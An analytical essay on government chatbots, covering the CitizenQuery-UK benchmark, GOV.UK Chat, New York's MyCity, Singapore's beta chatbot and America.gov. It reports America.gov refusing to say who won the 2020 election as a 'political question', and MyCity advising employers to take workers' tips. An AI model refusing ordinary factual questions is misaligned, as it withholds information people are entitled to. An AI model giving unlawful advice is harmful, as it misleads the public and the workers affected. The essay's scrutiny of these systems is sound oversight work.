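The Open Data Institute gives examples of very bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B's output incorrectly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, which could have sent a parent to a lawyer unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B's output to a pregnant woman said that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

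The tested models declined to answer at most 1.4% of questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference probably results from design. The models answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK, and nothing stopped them from guessing when they didn't know. The Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one. Asking for shorter answers does not seem to replace that restraint. When the researchers showed the models three short examples to imitate, six models made fewer claims, and five of them became less accurate.

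The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model and may have scored the answers too leniently. Claude Haiku 4.5 could score 0.87 only if the grader accepted at least 77% of the claims in Haiku's average answer. But Haiku's answers made about 17 more claims than the reference answers had facts, and a short reference can hardly support that many. The models tested are also at least about a year old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current products.

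CitizenQuery-UK could still help oversee GOV.UK Chat, because the benchmark's data and code are public. The GOV.UK Chat team reports that its assistant beats widely used consumer chatbots on government questions, but it has not published the scores. Outsiders could check this claim by running the assistant and the chatbots on the benchmark. The reference answers would have to be up to date first, or the grader would mark a correct answer about a new rule as wrong.

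### Three other government chatbots

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it was advising people to break the law, for example by telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Any competent employment lawyer on the city's staff could have caught that by asking a few dozen obvious questions. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings instead of withdrawing it immediately. In January 2026, nearly two years after the report, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down. That delay is a good argument for agreeing on suspension rules before launch.

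Singapore's government was testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that the agencies involved, GovTech and the Public Service Division, do not see it as a replacement for helplines or for officers who speak to the public. If the agencies keep those services, people will still be able to call a helpline or speak to an officer when the chatbot gives a wrong answer or none.

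The US government's America.gov, which runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, raises a different problem. On the day it launched, 29 September 2026, it correctly stated that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that while President Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the site began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that the next morning one Axios journalist got a refusal while a colleague in Arkansas got the right answer. By the time their article appeared, the journalist was getting the right answer again.

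The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether anyone had changed the chatbot's settings, and that it went on contradicting Trump about inflation. The timing does look suspicious, and the headline on Weissert's article attributes the change to the White House, but the answers could have changed without officials censoring the chatbot. A former government technology official told Lotz that the question might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so that the reply varies by chance. The two models might also treat the question differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

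Repeated tests can detect a change in a chatbot's answers, but people can learn the reason only from the operator's records. The White House replied with a general promise of accurate information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's restrictions. A public log with the date, author and reason for every change to a chatbot's instructions would let people tell whether a change was a political order or a technical accident. Such a log will matter more in early 2027, when the next version of America.gov is due to let people complete applications, such as enrolling in Medicare.
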